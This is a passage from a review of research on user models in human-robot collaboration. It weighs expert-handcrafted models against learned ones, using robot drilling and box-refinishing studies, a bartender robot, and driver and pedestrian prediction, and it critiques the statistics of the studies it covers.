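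The effect appears in one of Abbeel and Ng's driving styles, in which the demonstrator stayed in the middle lane, ignored other cars and so hit the ones in that lane. The learned policy imitated this well, but its reward function gave collisions a small positive weight, as if the driver had slightly wanted them.

Watching people in more varied situations can narrow the possibilities. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove that observing people in sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity, if their choices are random in a particular way that makes better actions more likely. For the drilling robot, this would mean recording the same people on several different jobs.

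Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption that people choose well. They treat behaviour as the product of a reward and a *planner*, the process that turns a person's wishes into actions, including their biases and mistakes. Any reward then fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. A safe person's demonstration fits somebody who hates early drilling and acts sensibly as well as it fits somebody who loves early drilling and always does the opposite of what they want.

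The second explanation is absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simpler explanations does not exclude it, because reversing both the reward and the planner barely lengthens the description. Their argument depends on what counts as a reasonable language for describing rewards and planners, which they leave partly informal. They conclude that inference needs assumptions about how people plan, which observation alone cannot provide.

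They also accept that existing methods can work well on well-specified problems. Assuming that people mostly do what they want is safe enough for a healthy adult placing three screws. It is less safe for the users of COACH, because the algorithm would learn that a resident who forgot the soap dislikes soap.

Carreno-Medrano and colleagues address a milder version of this problem by estimating a person's skill together with their preferences. Their model represents skill as a single number for how often someone chooses badly by their own standards. In simulation, estimating both produced errors about a hundred times smaller, on average, than starting from incorrect assumptions about either. But because the model treats mistakes as random, it describes a clumsy beginner better than someone who forgets the same step every day.

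### Demonstrations, labels, sensors and patience

The drilling study needed 18 people, and the box study recruited 15 to provide demonstrations before its 36 test participants arrived. The papers report numbers of people and demonstrations rather than hours, so this effort is not directly comparable with the six hours an engineer spent on the factory kit.

Demonstrations are also imperfect evidence of what people want. When the robot took the human's role in the drilling study, it performed its actions in the order the person would have chosen only 88% of the time, so people were showing their preferences to a slightly unfamiliar partner. In the box study, the demonstrators specified the robot's movements themselves. When test participants later directed the robot by voice, some reached a comfortable position quickly and others took several unnecessary steps. If demonstrators do the same,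 the algorithm will treat those steps as preferences.

With clustering, nobody has to label each demonstration as "safe" or "efficient" beforehand, though an expert in the drilling study labeled them anyway to check the result. Learning the robot's observation probabilities would require labels. To estimate how often a camera wrongly reports that a person has stepped back, for example, someone must record what the person really did. Nikolaidis and colleagues left learning these probabilities to future work.

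The box study used eight motion-capture cameras to track a special glove. Software averaged the hand's position over fixed intervals and registered an action whenever two successive averages differed by more than a set threshold. A factory collecting its own demonstrations this way would need similar equipment and someone to choose the interval and threshold.

A robot can learn while it works instead of from data recorded in advance, but then people have to work with it while it still performs poorly. Nikolaidis and colleagues mention a robotic wheelchair whose users gave spoken commands and scored every action it took. *Learning Human Contribution Preferences in Collaborative Human-Robot Tasks* (Zhao, Simmons and Admoni, 2023) measured this early disadvantage in simulation. A robot and its partner cleared objects from a workspace over six rounds, and the robot had to learn which objects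 the partner preferred to handle. One version steered towards situations where the partner's next choice would reveal more about those preferences. It did worse than the ordinary version in the first round with perfectly rational partners, and in the first two rounds with erratic ones. Afterwards it did about as well or marginally better.

That drawback is minor in a six-round simulation where the robot already had a complete list of its partner's possible preferences. It could matter more with real people, because their preferences may not be on the list, and a worker who dislikes the robot in the first round may stop working with it before the third.

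### A few types or a model for each person

Nikolaidis and colleagues chose a few types because learning a new model for each person would be tedious and require a lot of data. With types, the robot only has to work out which one a new worker belongs to. But it must assign everyone to an existing type. The person who demonstrated P D P P D D fits neither type well, and a belief of 0.57 makes them look like an uncertain case of "efficient" or "safe" when they may want something else. Nikolaidis and colleagues suggested starting from a type and refining it for the individual, but left this to future work.

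*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) updates the case for user types by considering devices such as exoskeletons, powered frames that help people walk. US regulators require software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation for medical exoskeletons, and learning a separate policy for every user would multiply that work. A single policy for everybody would be easier to check but could neglect people with minority preferences.

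Kim and colleagues' method also uses hard expectation-maximization, but it learns from users' labels of short recordings as good or bad, and a neural network calculates the reward. A type with only two or three members could easily overfit to their few labels. The method therefore gives every user a small influence on every type, much as adding one to the counts prevents zero probabilities for actions a type's members happened not to take. In simulated walking and running tasks with sparse, noisy labels, the resulting policies served users better than a single shared policy or a separate policy for each user. The company deploying the robot chooses the number of types, partly according to how many policies it can validate.

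### Learning from fewer, better questions

Several recent methods replace some demonstrations with *preference queries*, in which the robot shows two ways of doing a task and the person picks one. Picking takes less effort than demonstrating, but each answer contains less information, so the choice of question matters.

In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot starts with demonstrations and looks for features the person seems to have paid little attention to. Someone teaching a robot to carry coffee might keep it well away from a laptop but be inconsistent about its distance from people. The robot keeps what it learned about the laptop, discards its estimate about people, and asks the person to compare two routes that differ in their distance from people, explaining what to look at. In simulations that began with ten demonstrations, discarding the unreliable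 estimates improved results by up to 30.8% over standard query selection when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a user study, both the better questions and the explanations helped. The method still needs a list of candidate features.

*CRED* (2026) tested another way of choosing queries with 25 participants, who answered six queries per task and found its questions less mentally demanding than the alternatives. To be able to score the learned rewards, the experimenters told participants which trade-offs to treat as correct. The study therefore measured how well the robot recovered an assigned preference, which people may express more consistently than their own.

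A robot can also learn more from demonstrations if the person says what matters. *Masked IRL* (2025) uses a language model to identify which parts of the situation are relevant to an instruction, and trains the reward function to ignore the rest. It performed up to 15% better than earlier methods that combined demonstrations with language, using up to 4.7 times less data.

Robots controlled by a single large network still need examples to learn a user's preferences. *LIBERO-PeRM* (2026) tested vision-language-action policies on 312 simulated tasks involving personal preferences. The policies struggled to follow preferences they had not been trained on. Further training on demonstrations allowed the policies to learn these preferences, but they still had difficulty applying the preferences to new layouts and tasks.

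A robot can need hundreds of answers to learn a person's preferences, even when it chooses its questions well. In a simulation in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), a robot asking random questions needed 958 answers to bring its error in predicting preferences down to 10%. Choosing the most informative question each time reduced this to 563, and choosing questions near the boundary between liked and disliked outcomes reduced it to 413. At ten seconds an answer, 413 questions would take a person more than an hour. These reductions also depended on a flexible reward function. With a weighted sum instead, the error stopped falling before it reached 10%, however many questions the robot asked.

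## What happened when both kinds were tested on the same task?

Nikolaidis and colleagues compared a handcrafted user model with a learned one twice, first in a simulation of the place-and-drill task and then in an experiment with people on the box-refinishing task. All the models were MOMDPs with the person's type as the hidden variable, so they differed in where the types and rewards came from, not in how the robot planned with them.

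In both studies, the expert wrote the model after studying recorded demonstrations of the task, so the experiments compared two ways of interpreting recordings. Neither tested a model that an expert had written from knowledge of the task alone.

### The drilling task, in simulation

To test the clustering, Nikolaidis and colleagues left out one of their 18 participants at a time. The algorithm formed its types from the other 17 people's 51 demonstrations, then assigned the missing person to a type using a weighted average over that person's three demonstrations. A human expert who did not know about the algorithm labelled the same people by hand. The algorithm's assignments matched the expert's labels 96.5% of the time on average. (One mismatch among 18 people would give 94.4%, so the figure presumably averages several runs.)

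Nikolaidis and colleagues attribute this result to the clear gap between the groups, which an expert could identify as easily as an algorithm could. They do not report how many people were in each group. If 14 of the 18 had been "efficient", a program that called everyone efficient would have matched 78% of the labels.

The researchers next compared a policy computed from the learned model with one computed from an expert's model, for which a domain expert had divided the demonstrations by hand and written a reward function. They simulated the job 100 times for each participant. The simulated person usually placed the screws in the order the real participant had used, but with probability ε placed a random screw instead. The researchers had to add this randomness because the real participants had mostly repeated the order they had demonstrated. As ε rose, the learned policy's reward held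 steady and remained comparable to that of the expert's policy.

This randomness was mild. Nikolaidis and colleagues found that the order of the screws had no effect on the clustering, so a simulated person who picked screws at random was still clearly either safe or efficient. The simulation included no one who changed their mind about the drilling halfway through or wanted one screw drilled early and the others late.

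The paper also does not identify the reward function that scored the runs. If it was the learned one, the learned policy had an advantage, because the planner had computed that policy to do well on that function. If it was the expert's, the expert's policy had the advantage, and a tie would be more impressive for the learned policy. If each policy was scored by its own function, the totals can't be compared, because the two functions may use different scales. Nikolaidis and colleagues plotted the policies on one axis, which suggests that they used a single function but doesn't show which. They also reported no statistical test of the difference between the learned policy and the expert's.

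The omission may matter little on such a simple task. The robot could only drill or wait, and it began each job with a belief based on three demonstrations from the same person, so it was usually almost certain of that person's type. Any reward function that favours early drilling for efficient people and penalises it for safe people would then lead to nearly the same behaviour, and policies that drill at the same moments earn the same score under any scoring rule. For the same reason, the simulation was unlikely to expose a badly scaled reward function, which causes problems when the robot is unsure which type of person it is working with.

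The same simulation included a third policy, from a method called *cross-training*, in which the robot learns a separate model for each person by swapping roles with them. It did as well as the others when people repeated their demonstrations, but fell behind as the demonstrations became more random. Cross-training used only one person's demonstrations, so it had little information about arrangements of screws that this person had never produced, while the type-based model could draw on everyone in the group. Since both models were learned, the gap between them depended on how each algorithm used the data.

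### The box task, with people

For the 2015 study, Nikolaidis and colleagues recruited 36 people to refinish a box attached to an ABB industrial robot. Each person worked from four places, known as far-left, middle-left, middle-right and far-right, and each place called for a different position and tilt of the box. Everybody did the task under three conditions:

- Under manual control, the participant told the robot aloud how to move the box.
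- With the handcrafted model, the robot moved the box by itself, following a policy computed from an expert's types and rewards.
- With the learned model, the robot also moved by itself, but algorithms had supplied the types and rewards.

The researchers assigned equal numbers of people to each of the six possible orders of the three conditions, so that practice or tiredness would not favour one condition. After each condition, participants rated the robot on five-point scales. Two participants left a page of the questionnaire blank, so the researchers dropped them and removed one person at random from each of the other four groups to keep the orders balanced. This left 30 participants.

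The expert watched the demonstrations that 15 other people had provided and decided there were four human types, based on people's final position when they completed the task. There was apparently one type for each place where participants had to stand. After writing a reward function for each type, the expert computed a policy, looked at what the robot did, and changed the rewards, repeating these steps several times until the policy was satisfactory. The paper does not report how long this took or what counted as satisfactory.

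The clustering algorithm also produced four types but it divided people differently. Its groups depended on whether the box went to the left or the right, and on whether it was tilted and lowered.

Nikolaidis and colleagues predicted that participants would find the two automatic robots about equally good. They also expected both robots to seem more anticipatory than a manually controlled one and to make the team faster.

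### How an equivalence test works

An ordinary significance test starts by assuming that two conditions are the same. It yields a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if that assumption were true. A high p-value does not prove that the conditions are the same, because a small or noisy study can easily miss a real difference. To support a claim of similarity, researchers need an *equivalence test*, which starts from the opposite assumption. They choose a margin Δ, the size at which a difference would begin to matter, and assume that the true difference δ is at least that large:

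H₀: δ ≤ −Δ or δ ≥ Δ

H₁: −Δ < δ < Δ

The usual procedure is to run two one-sided tests (TOST), one for whether δ is above −Δ and the other for whether it is below Δ. The researchers can reject H₀ and call the conditions equivalent only if both tests are significant, so the larger of the two p-values determines the result.

Suppose 30 people rate two robots on a five-point scale (the numbers here are invented). On average they rate one robot 0.1 points higher, and the standard deviation of their individual differences is 1, so the standard error is 1/√30, or 0.18. With an equivalence margin of 0.5 points, the observed difference is 0.4 points, or 2.2 standard errors, below the upper limit, and the p-value is about 0.02. With a margin of 0.3 points, it is only 1.1 standard errors below the limit and the p-value is about 0.14, so the ratings of the two robots no longer count as equivalent.

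For this reason a reader needs to know the margin. In lecture slides, Fitzgerald, of the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, describes the choice of margin as a subjective judgement that differs between research questions. Campbell and Gustafson (2018) note in *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* that researchers are normally expected to set the margin before they see any data, and that a claim of equivalence is meaningless if the margin is too large.

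Nikolaidis and colleagues ran an equivalence test (TOST) on five of their ratings and found the handcrafted and learned models equivalent on all five: the robot's intelligence (p below 0.01), its trustworthiness (p below 0.01), the accuracy of its actions (p = 0.02), how well it anticipated the participant (p = 0.03) and the smoothness of its movements (p = 0.04). They do not state the equivalence margin. They say they followed an earlier study of robot motion, but that study's main measure was whether people guessed the robot's goal correctly, so its margin would not apply to a five-point scale.

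These results are good evidence that people could hardly tell the two robots apart if the margin was a quarter of a point, but if it was a full point, they are compatible with a difference that would matter in a factory. Three of the five p-values are also close enough to 0.05 that a somewhat narrower margin could have reversed the conclusion.

### The one rating that differed

Participants agreed more strongly that the robot was responsive to them when it used the learned model. The paper gives these p-values for the two statements it tested across all three conditions:

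| Statement | Learned v. handcrafted | Learned v. manual | Handcrafted v. manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The robot was responsive to me." | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| "The robot anticipated my actions." | 0.34 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |

The abstract and the conclusion give the first figure as "p < 0.01", slightly stronger than the 0.01 in the table. The difference matters a little because the result is not far from the threshold for significance. Participants rated at least six qualities, and Nikolaidis and colleagues report a difference between the automatic robots only on responsiveness. They corrected for multiple comparisons but do not say whether the correction covered the number of statements as well as the three pairs of conditions. If it covered only the pairs, also correcting for six statements would raise the p-value from 0.01 to about 0.06. They had also predicted no difference here,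 so the finding is better treated as a lead for another experiment than as a confirmed result.

The first row of the table suggests another reading of the result. The handcrafted robot differed significantly from manual control on responsiveness, but the learned robot did not. The paper does not give the direction of that difference, but manual control probably scored higher. If the handcrafted robot had scored above manual control, the learned robot, which people rated higher still, should also have differed significantly from manual control. A robot that does what it is told will naturally seem responsive. Acting by itself may have made the robot seem less responsive, with a smaller drop for the learned version than for the handcrafted one.

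Both automatic robots clearly beat manual control on anticipation, and neither beat the other. This benefit came from planning with human types, whether those types were handcrafted or learned.

### The times

Participants finished soonest on average with the learned model and took longest with the handcrafted one. Subtracting the time they stood idle gives the time they spent working:

| Mean per participant, in seconds | Manual control | Handcrafted model | Learned model |
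|---|---|---|---|
| Completion time (standard deviation) | 107.4 (33.0) | 111.4 (8.85) | 102.8 (8.33) |
| Idle time (standard deviation) | 89.8 (33.7) | 92.9 (7.67) | 85.2 (8.3) |
| Working time | 17.6 | 18.5 | 17.6 |

Nikolaidis and colleagues compared all three conditions together in an analysis of variance and found no significant difference in completion time or idle time, so they concluded that their prediction of faster teamwork lacked adequate support.

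That test was a poor way to compare the two models, however, because times under manual control varied so widely that they could hide a consistent gap between the automatic conditions. As a rough check, the published figures give a gap in completion time of 8.6 seconds. Its standard error is at most (8.33 + 8.85)/√30, or 3.1 seconds, which would occur if the people who were fastest with one model were always the slowest with the other. The gap is therefore at least 2.7 standard errors, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.01 or less. If the printed standard deviations are correct, a direct comparison would probably have shown that people finished faster with the learned model. The difference is about 8%, and nearly all of it comes from less waiting.

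Times varied much less under automatic control than under manual control, which is useful in a factory because predictable times make planning easier. Nikolaidis and colleagues credit their own method with this improvement, but times were nearly as consistent with the handcrafted model.

After seeing the data, the researchers also looked at each working position separately. At the far-left position, manual control was significantly faster than the learned model, because people could bring the box to a comfortable place by asking for a few horizontal movements. The learned model was faster at the far-right and middle-left positions. (The paper describes people struggling at middle-right but gives the test for middle-left, so one label is probably wrong.) The paper reports no times by position for the handcrafted model, so we don't know at which positions the robot lost time when using it.

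Participants' comments fit this pattern. One said she had to think about how to rotate the box, and others liked standing still while the robot moved. Several preferred being in charge and complained that both automatic robots moved unnecessarily. People who were quick at directing the robot tended to prefer doing so (r = −0.58 between their time under manual control and their preference for it). They might benefit more from a faster way to give commands than from a better user model.

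### Why the learned model may have done better

Nikolaidis and colleagues suggest that the clustering explains the higher rating for responsiveness. The expert grouped people by where they ended up, while the algorithm compared whole sequences of human and robot actions. A robot whose model includes how people get to a position might recognise their preference and respond sooner. The waiting times are consistent with this, but the experiment did not test it.

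The experiment could not test it because the types and the rewards changed together. Separating their effects would take four models:

| | Expert's rewards | Learned rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's types | Tested | Not tested |
| Learned types | Not tested | Tested |

The rewards could have produced the same result without the clustering. If the expert set a heavy penalty for moving the box the wrong way, the planner would have made the robot wait until the person's type was nearly certain. Participants would then have stood idle for longer and found the robot less responsive, as they did. Lowering that penalty might have been enough to remove the difference between the two kinds of model.

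Both models also relied on observation probabilities that the researchers wrote by hand. Because the models had different types, each presumably needed its own set. One set may have suited its model better than the other, and the paper does not include either set.

The largest limitation is that only one expert took part. Thirty participants are enough to estimate how much people differ in their opinion of a robot, but they provide no information about how much experts differ in the models they write. A second expert might have grouped the demonstrators by path, or kept adjusting the rewards for longer. The results support the claim that a learned model matched or slightly beat one handcrafted model on a task with four clear preferences and 15 demonstrators to learn from, but they do not show that learning beats handcrafting in general.

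Nikolaidis and colleagues won the Best Enabling Technology Award for this work at the 2015 ACM/IEEE conference on human-robot interaction, but no replication of either study seems to have appeared by October 2026. When Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues (2017) summarized the work in *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, they reported the advantages over manual control but left out the comparison with the expert.

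### A bartender that must notice its customers

In *Automatically classifying user engagement for dynamic multi-party human-robot interaction*, Foster, Gaschler and Giuliani compared the two approaches on the part of the user model that the box study had left handwritten, the link between sensor readings and what a person wants. They used a robot bartender that had to decide whether each person near the bar wanted to be served.

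The handwritten rule came from observations of customers in real bars. Under this rule, a person wants service if their head is less than 30 centimetres from the bar and their torso is turned less than 10 degrees away from it. The alternative was a set of standard learning algorithms trained on 5,090 video frames, each of which an expert had labelled by whether the person shown wanted attention.

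In cross-validation on those frames, the best algorithm was right 95.4% of the time and the rule 65.5%. Answering "does not want service" every time would have scored 78%. Foster and colleagues attribute the rule's low accuracy largely to the camera system, which had trouble measuring which way people's bodies faced, one of the two measurements the rule relied on.

The test also favoured the algorithms. The system recorded a frame about every 200 milliseconds, and the researchers treated each frame as a separate example, so the training data could include near-copies of the test frames. The best algorithm worked by finding the most similar frame in its training data, which is easy to do successfully when there are near-copies. Training on everyone except one person and testing on that person, repeated for each person as in the drilling study, avoids the problem.

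Foster and colleagues then recorded six new videos of two people, one of whom had appeared in the training data. On these 361 frames, the rule was among the best classifiers, while the algorithm that had previously come first did worse than answering "does not want service" every time. The best scores were only about 0.6 to 0.7, where 1 is perfect. Two people are too few to establish that rules generalise better, but the reversal shows that testing on familiar data can be misleading.

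Between these two tests, 41 participants had ordered drinks from the robot, with 58 interactions usable after technical faults ruled out the rest. Both versions detected 98% of customers, but nearly everybody in the study wanted a drink, so a robot that offered service to anyone who walked past would have scored just as well. The rule changed its classification less often, 12.0 times per interaction against 17.6 for the trained classifier. Participants' opinions of the robot did not depend on which version they met. Foster, Gaschler and Giuliani (2013), in *How can I help you?*, had reported that the trained classifier detected customers sooner. In the later article, its average detection time was still lower, at 4.0 seconds against 5.4 for the rule, but the difference was not significant.

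A final classifier, which accounted for how a customer's behaviour developed over time, did about as well as the others on the new videos and was more stable. Foster and colleagues still concluded that the simple rule could be the better choice for this task, because it performed competitively and needed no training data.

### Simulated drivers and simulated hands

The most recent comparison, *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (Jiang, Kulic and colleagues, 2026), uses models of people for a different purpose, to simulate people for robots to practise with. The two tasks are motorway driving and handing over an object. The rule-based drivers follow standard formulas for keeping a distance and changing lanes, with some numbers fitted to recordings of German motorways, so they are partly handcrafted and partly learned. The data-driven drivers are neural networks trained on the same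 recordings.

When Jiang and colleagues tested the models on a simulated three-lane road, the rule-based models had crash rates of 0.06% or less. The networks' crash rates ranged from 45% to 63%, and one network had a drive-off rate of 75%. A likely reason is that a formula for keeping distance applies in any situation, while a network trained to copy competent drivers gets few examples of recovering from a near-collision.

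Yet one of the networks came closest to real drivers when the researchers compared overall patterns of speed, acceleration and distance between cars. Its average divergence from the human data was 0.03, where 0 is a perfect match, while the rule-based drivers scored between 0.23 and 0.31. Cars that accelerated at random scored 0.05, which was also closer to the human data than the rule-based drivers, even though they had a crash rate of 91%.

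In the handover task, the researchers used recordings of pairs of people to model the hand of the person giving the object. A learned model that represents each movement as a weighted combination of simple components had a divergence of 0.50 from the human data. A handwritten model based on elliptical paths did nearly as well, at 0.67. The other handwritten model, which moves the hand smoothly in a straight line, scored 2.37, and two neural networks scored 1.49 and 2.10. Whether a handwritten model beat the neural networks therefore depended on which path the expert chose.

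## What do expert-built models get right?

An expert who handcrafts a user model supplies both its structure (what matters to people and how it affects what they do) and the numbers that go into it. The box-refinishing study changed both at once, so it can't show which was worth the expert's time. One argument for using experts is that the structure is the valuable part, because it would be slow to learn from data. Testing this requires comparing a model that has an expert's structure and learned numbers with one that learns both.

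*On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Swamy, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) describes such a test with a simulated robot car. The robot is in the middle of three lanes, and two trucks ahead of it block the middle and right lanes. Another driver is behind it, in the middle or left lane. The robot can let the driver pass and then pull into the left lane, but it earns more reward by merging in front of the driver, which requires the driver to make room.

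The researchers compared three methods:

- A structured model assumes that the driver pursues a reward, a weighted sum of five features. The researchers chose the features: closeness to the other car, closeness to the lane edges, forward progress, harsh acceleration or steering, and leaving the road. Inverse reinforcement learning found the weights.
- A neural network predicts the driver's movements from both cars' recent movements and the robot's plan, and assumes nothing about what the driver wants.
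- *Model-free* learning uses no user model. The robot tries actions and repeats those that earn reward.

### Why the structured model merges before it has seen a merge

The structured model predicts that the driver will respond to the robot's plan u_R with the plan that is best for the driver:

u_H*(u_R) = argmax over u_H of R_H(x, u_H, u_R; θ)

Here x is the position and speed of both cars, θ is the list of weights, and R_H is the driver's total reward over the next five time steps. The robot then chooses the u_R that maximizes its own reward, given this response. Because u_R appears in the driver's reward, changing the robot's plan can change the predicted response.

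The structured model and the network were both first trained on recordings of the simulated driver alone on the road. They then made similar predictions, but the robot merged in front of the driver when it used the structured model and waited when it used the network.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the driver slows down by s metres per second, choosing s to minimise s² − w·k·s. The term s² penalises losing speed, w is the weight on keeping clear of other cars, and k is 1 if the robot merges in front and 0 if it doesn't. The driver's best choice is s = wk/2. In recordings of a driver alone, k is always 0, so the driver never slows down. A network trained on these recordings learns to predict s = 0, and nothing in them would teach it to predict anything else after a merge. A structured model with w = 4 predicts that the driver will slow down by 2 metres per second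 when the robot merges in front.

However, those recordings fit every value of w equally well, including 0, so the 4 can't have come from them. In the study, the initial training left the weight on closeness above zero. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that the structured model would have done no better than the network if it had started from a different point and had no later recordings of the robot affecting the driver. Its early success depended on the experts including closeness as a feature and on the starting weight being above zero.

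### Why the network never tries the merge

Adding recordings of the driver near a robot car travelling at constant speed then improved the structured model, but a robot using a network trained on the same recordings still let the driver pass. The driver reacted only mildly to the robot in the recordings, while the merge required a strong reaction.

This is an example of *covariate shift*, in which the situations that arise in use differ from those in the training data. A robot can cause the shift itself, because a new user model leads to new plans, which put people in situations that nobody has recorded.

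The usual remedy is to let the robot act on its current model, record what happens, retrain the model and repeat. This failed too. The network initially predicted that the driver wouldn't make room, so the robot waited. The new recordings therefore contained only waiting, and the prediction never changed.

The network improved only when the researchers gave it recordings of an ideal robot, whose plans they had computed from the simulated driver's true reward. According to the paper's text, it then matched the structured model after about ten times as much data, but according to a caption, the robot using this network still let the driver pass on average, so the match may not have been complete. Nobody knows a real driver's true reward, but Swamy and colleagues suggest that recordings of people merging in front of each other could sometimes replace those of the ideal robot.

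Model-free learning needed several orders of magnitude more data than the other methods and never performed nearly as well as the structured model. It was at a disadvantage because the other methods had the equations for how the cars move, while it had to learn how they move by trial and error.

### How errors grow with the length of a task

Covariate shift does more damage over long tasks, because one mistake can lead to unfamiliar situations, where more mistakes follow. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, studied programs that copy an expert's actions. If a program errs with probability ε in the situations the expert meets, it can make up to T²ε mistakes over T steps when it acts on its own.

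*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains how a program's mistakes can compound. If the program errs with probability ε at each step, its first mistake comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). If it never recovers, it gets that step and every later one wrong, which is T − t + 1 steps in a task of T steps. Weighting these counts by their probabilities and adding them gives roughly εT²/2 expected mistakes when εT is small.

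With an error rate of 1% per step, a program that is lost after its first mistake makes an average of 0.53 mistakes over ten steps and 1.97 over twenty. A program that recovers at once averages 0.1 mistakes over ten steps and 0.2 over twenty. Doubling the length of the task therefore nearly quadruples the first program's mistakes but only doubles the second's.

Ross and colleagues address this by having the expert label the situations the program itself gets into. Mistakes then grow in proportion to T, if the expert could recover quickly from the program's errors. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that without such an assumption, no algorithm can avoid quadratic growth in the worst case, even if it can interact with the task while learning.

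For a user model, recordings of how people respond to the robot serve as the expert's labels, and the retrained network learned from such recordings. The theory guarantees good predictions in situations the robot encounters, but it doesn't ensure that the robot tries a merge. Since the robot planned only five steps at a time, the lack of merge data probably hurt the network more than accumulating errors did.

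### Drivers who break the expert's assumptions

So far the structured model had a large advantage, because the simulated driver used the same five features and planning method that the model assumed. The researchers therefore altered the driver in eight ways. They had already tested seven of these in an earlier version of the paper with the same title. In that version, Choudhury, Swamy and colleagues used a different task, in which the robot started behind the driver and did best by getting the driver to move aside.

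| Altered driver | How the driver differs from the model | Result in the earlier task |
|---|---|---|
| Obstructed view | Cannot see cars in its blind spots | Structured model stayed ahead |
| Protective of blind spots | Dislikes having a car there | Structured model stayed ahead |
| Cautious | Swerves away if the robot turns slightly towards its lane | Structured model stayed ahead |
| Limited control | Has half the acceleration and turning limits | Structured model stayed ahead |
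| Uneven distance | Minds a nearby car more in some directions than in others | Network ahead after 900 samples |
| Short planning | Plans one step ahead | Network ahead after 500 samples |
| Panicking | Drives slowly and stops if a car is close behind | Network far ahead with the most data |
| Aggressive | Wants to stay in front of the robot | Not tested |

In the earlier task, the structure helped until the driver's behavior departed too far from it. The structured model settled after only about 250 samples, while the network needed about a hundred times as much data with the unaltered driver. But some of the cases where the structured model still did better are weak evidence. For example, the cautious driver never had reason to swerve because both cars started in the same lane.

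In the merge task, the structured model did better at first with every altered driver. The network caught up in most cases but never overtook it, even though the researchers had again given the network recordings of the ideal robot where they could. Swamy and colleagues don't regard this as proof that the structured model predicted better, because it wrongly predicted that the aggressive driver would slow down. The robot merged as a result, and the merge happened to be beneficial beyond the five steps the robot could plan. They expect that a network with enough suitable data will usually do better eventually.

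Choudhury and colleagues also tested models trained on the original driver on the altered drivers, without retraining. The structured model did better with every altered driver. In the merge task it did better with most of them, while both models handled the cautious driver and the one protective of blind spots. Part of the advantage was again luck, because the drivers who had limited control, planned only a short way ahead or panicked were slower than the original. This made merging in front of them easier, and the structured model kept predicting that the merge would work.

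In all these tests an algorithm fitted the structured model's weights, so the results support the expert's choice of features but not hand-set numbers, such as the prompt costs in the SNAP handwashing model. The same researchers who chose the robot's features also wrote the programs that simulated every driver. Real drivers may differ from the model in ways that none of the eight alterations covers.

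### Real drivers at a roundabout

Sun, Jia and Dragan (2021), in *On complementing end-to-end human behavior predictors with planning*, made a similar comparison with recordings of real traffic. They trained a neural network and a model with expert-chosen features on 1,948 examples of cars leaving a roundabout by one lane, then tested both on cars using all the exits. Both models received each car's future path, so they only had to predict how the car would move along it.

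| Average error, in metres | Same exit as in training | All exits |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.53 | 2.96 |
| Expert-chosen features, learned weights | 0.72 | 0.80 |

The network was more accurate than the structured model in familiar situations, but its error grew more than fivefold on the wider test, while the structured model's error grew by about a tenth. Even at the familiar exit, many of the network's worst errors came from predicting that cars would keep going when they had stopped or slowed for a stop sign or congestion. Such cases were rare in the data.

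Sun and colleagues suggest that a network can get most examples right by relying on a convenient clue, such as using brake lights to predict that a car will brake. A model that assumes drivers avoid collisions can predict the braking earlier. The results fit this explanation but don't test it, because the experiment measured only predictions. A network trained on many exits would also have had less trouble with a new one.

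### A rule for pedestrians

Sometimes a single handwritten assumption is enough. The *constant-velocity* rule predicts that a pedestrian will keep walking at the same speed and in the same direction. If p_t is the latest position and p_{t−1} the one before, the predicted position k steps later is

p_{t+k} = p_t + k · (p_t − p_{t−1})

Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues (2019), in *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction*, compared the constant velocity model with neural networks on recordings of 1,950 pedestrians in five places. Each model used 3.2 seconds of walking to predict the next 4.8. The researchers trained each network on four places and tested it on the fifth. The constant velocity model's average error was 0.39 metres, compared with 0.44 and 0.45 for two of the best networks of the time.

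Nearly all of the rule's lead over the better of those networks came from recordings of a street by a hotel. Without them, the averages are 0.42 and 0.43. Most people in the hotel recordings walked up or down the picture, while in the other recordings most walked across it. The networks had learned to treat the usual direction as a general feature of walking. When Schöller and colleagues trained a basic network on relative movements and randomly rotated the training paths, its error at the hotel fell from 1.59 metres to 0.30, close to the rule's 0.27. The rule contains the expert's knowledge that the camera's orientation doesn't affect how people walk, while the networks needed modified training data to learn this.

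The rule ignores other pedestrians, which did little harm in these recordings. Even giving the networks the future paths of a person's nearest neighbours didn't make them more accurate. Ignoring others would work poorly for the lane merge, where the outcome depends on how one driver reacts to another car.

Newer networks have overtaken the constant-velocity rule on the same benchmark. Zhao, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *TrajEvo*, gave each method 20 guesses and counted only the best one, with the rule varying its direction at random. The rule's average error was 0.47 metres, against 0.20 for the best network. Schöller and colleagues reported 0.28 for the same variant of the rule, so scores from the two papers are not comparable. More elaborate handwritten rules did worse than constant velocity. One that assumes constant acceleration had an error of 1.44 metres, and one that treats people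 as repelling each other had an error of 1.06.

The gap between the rule and the networks narrows in unfamiliar places. When Zhao and colleagues tested the methods on a separate dataset, the rule had an average error of 16.3 pixels, while three networks trained on one set of the original scenes had errors of 14.5, 17.3 and 46.8 pixels. The two better networks still predicted people's final positions more accurately than the rule did.

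The rule is poor at predicting final positions because people turn. In *Pedestrian Motion Model Using Non-Parametric Trajectory Clustering and Discrete Transition Points* (2020), the rule correctly predicted where a pedestrian would end up 39% of the time, against 95% for a learned model. The measure favoured the learned model, which could predict several destinations and was counted as right if any of them was correct, but the gap is large.

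Researchers still use the rule in robots. *MPPI Planning with Gaussian-Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation* (2026) describes a robot that applies it to pedestrians on straight paths. This shows that the rule is convenient, but doesn't show that it outperforms a current network. The rule is still a sensible choice for short predictions in a new place with no local data, and a learned model that can't outperform it there is not worth using.

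### Inspection and rare dangers

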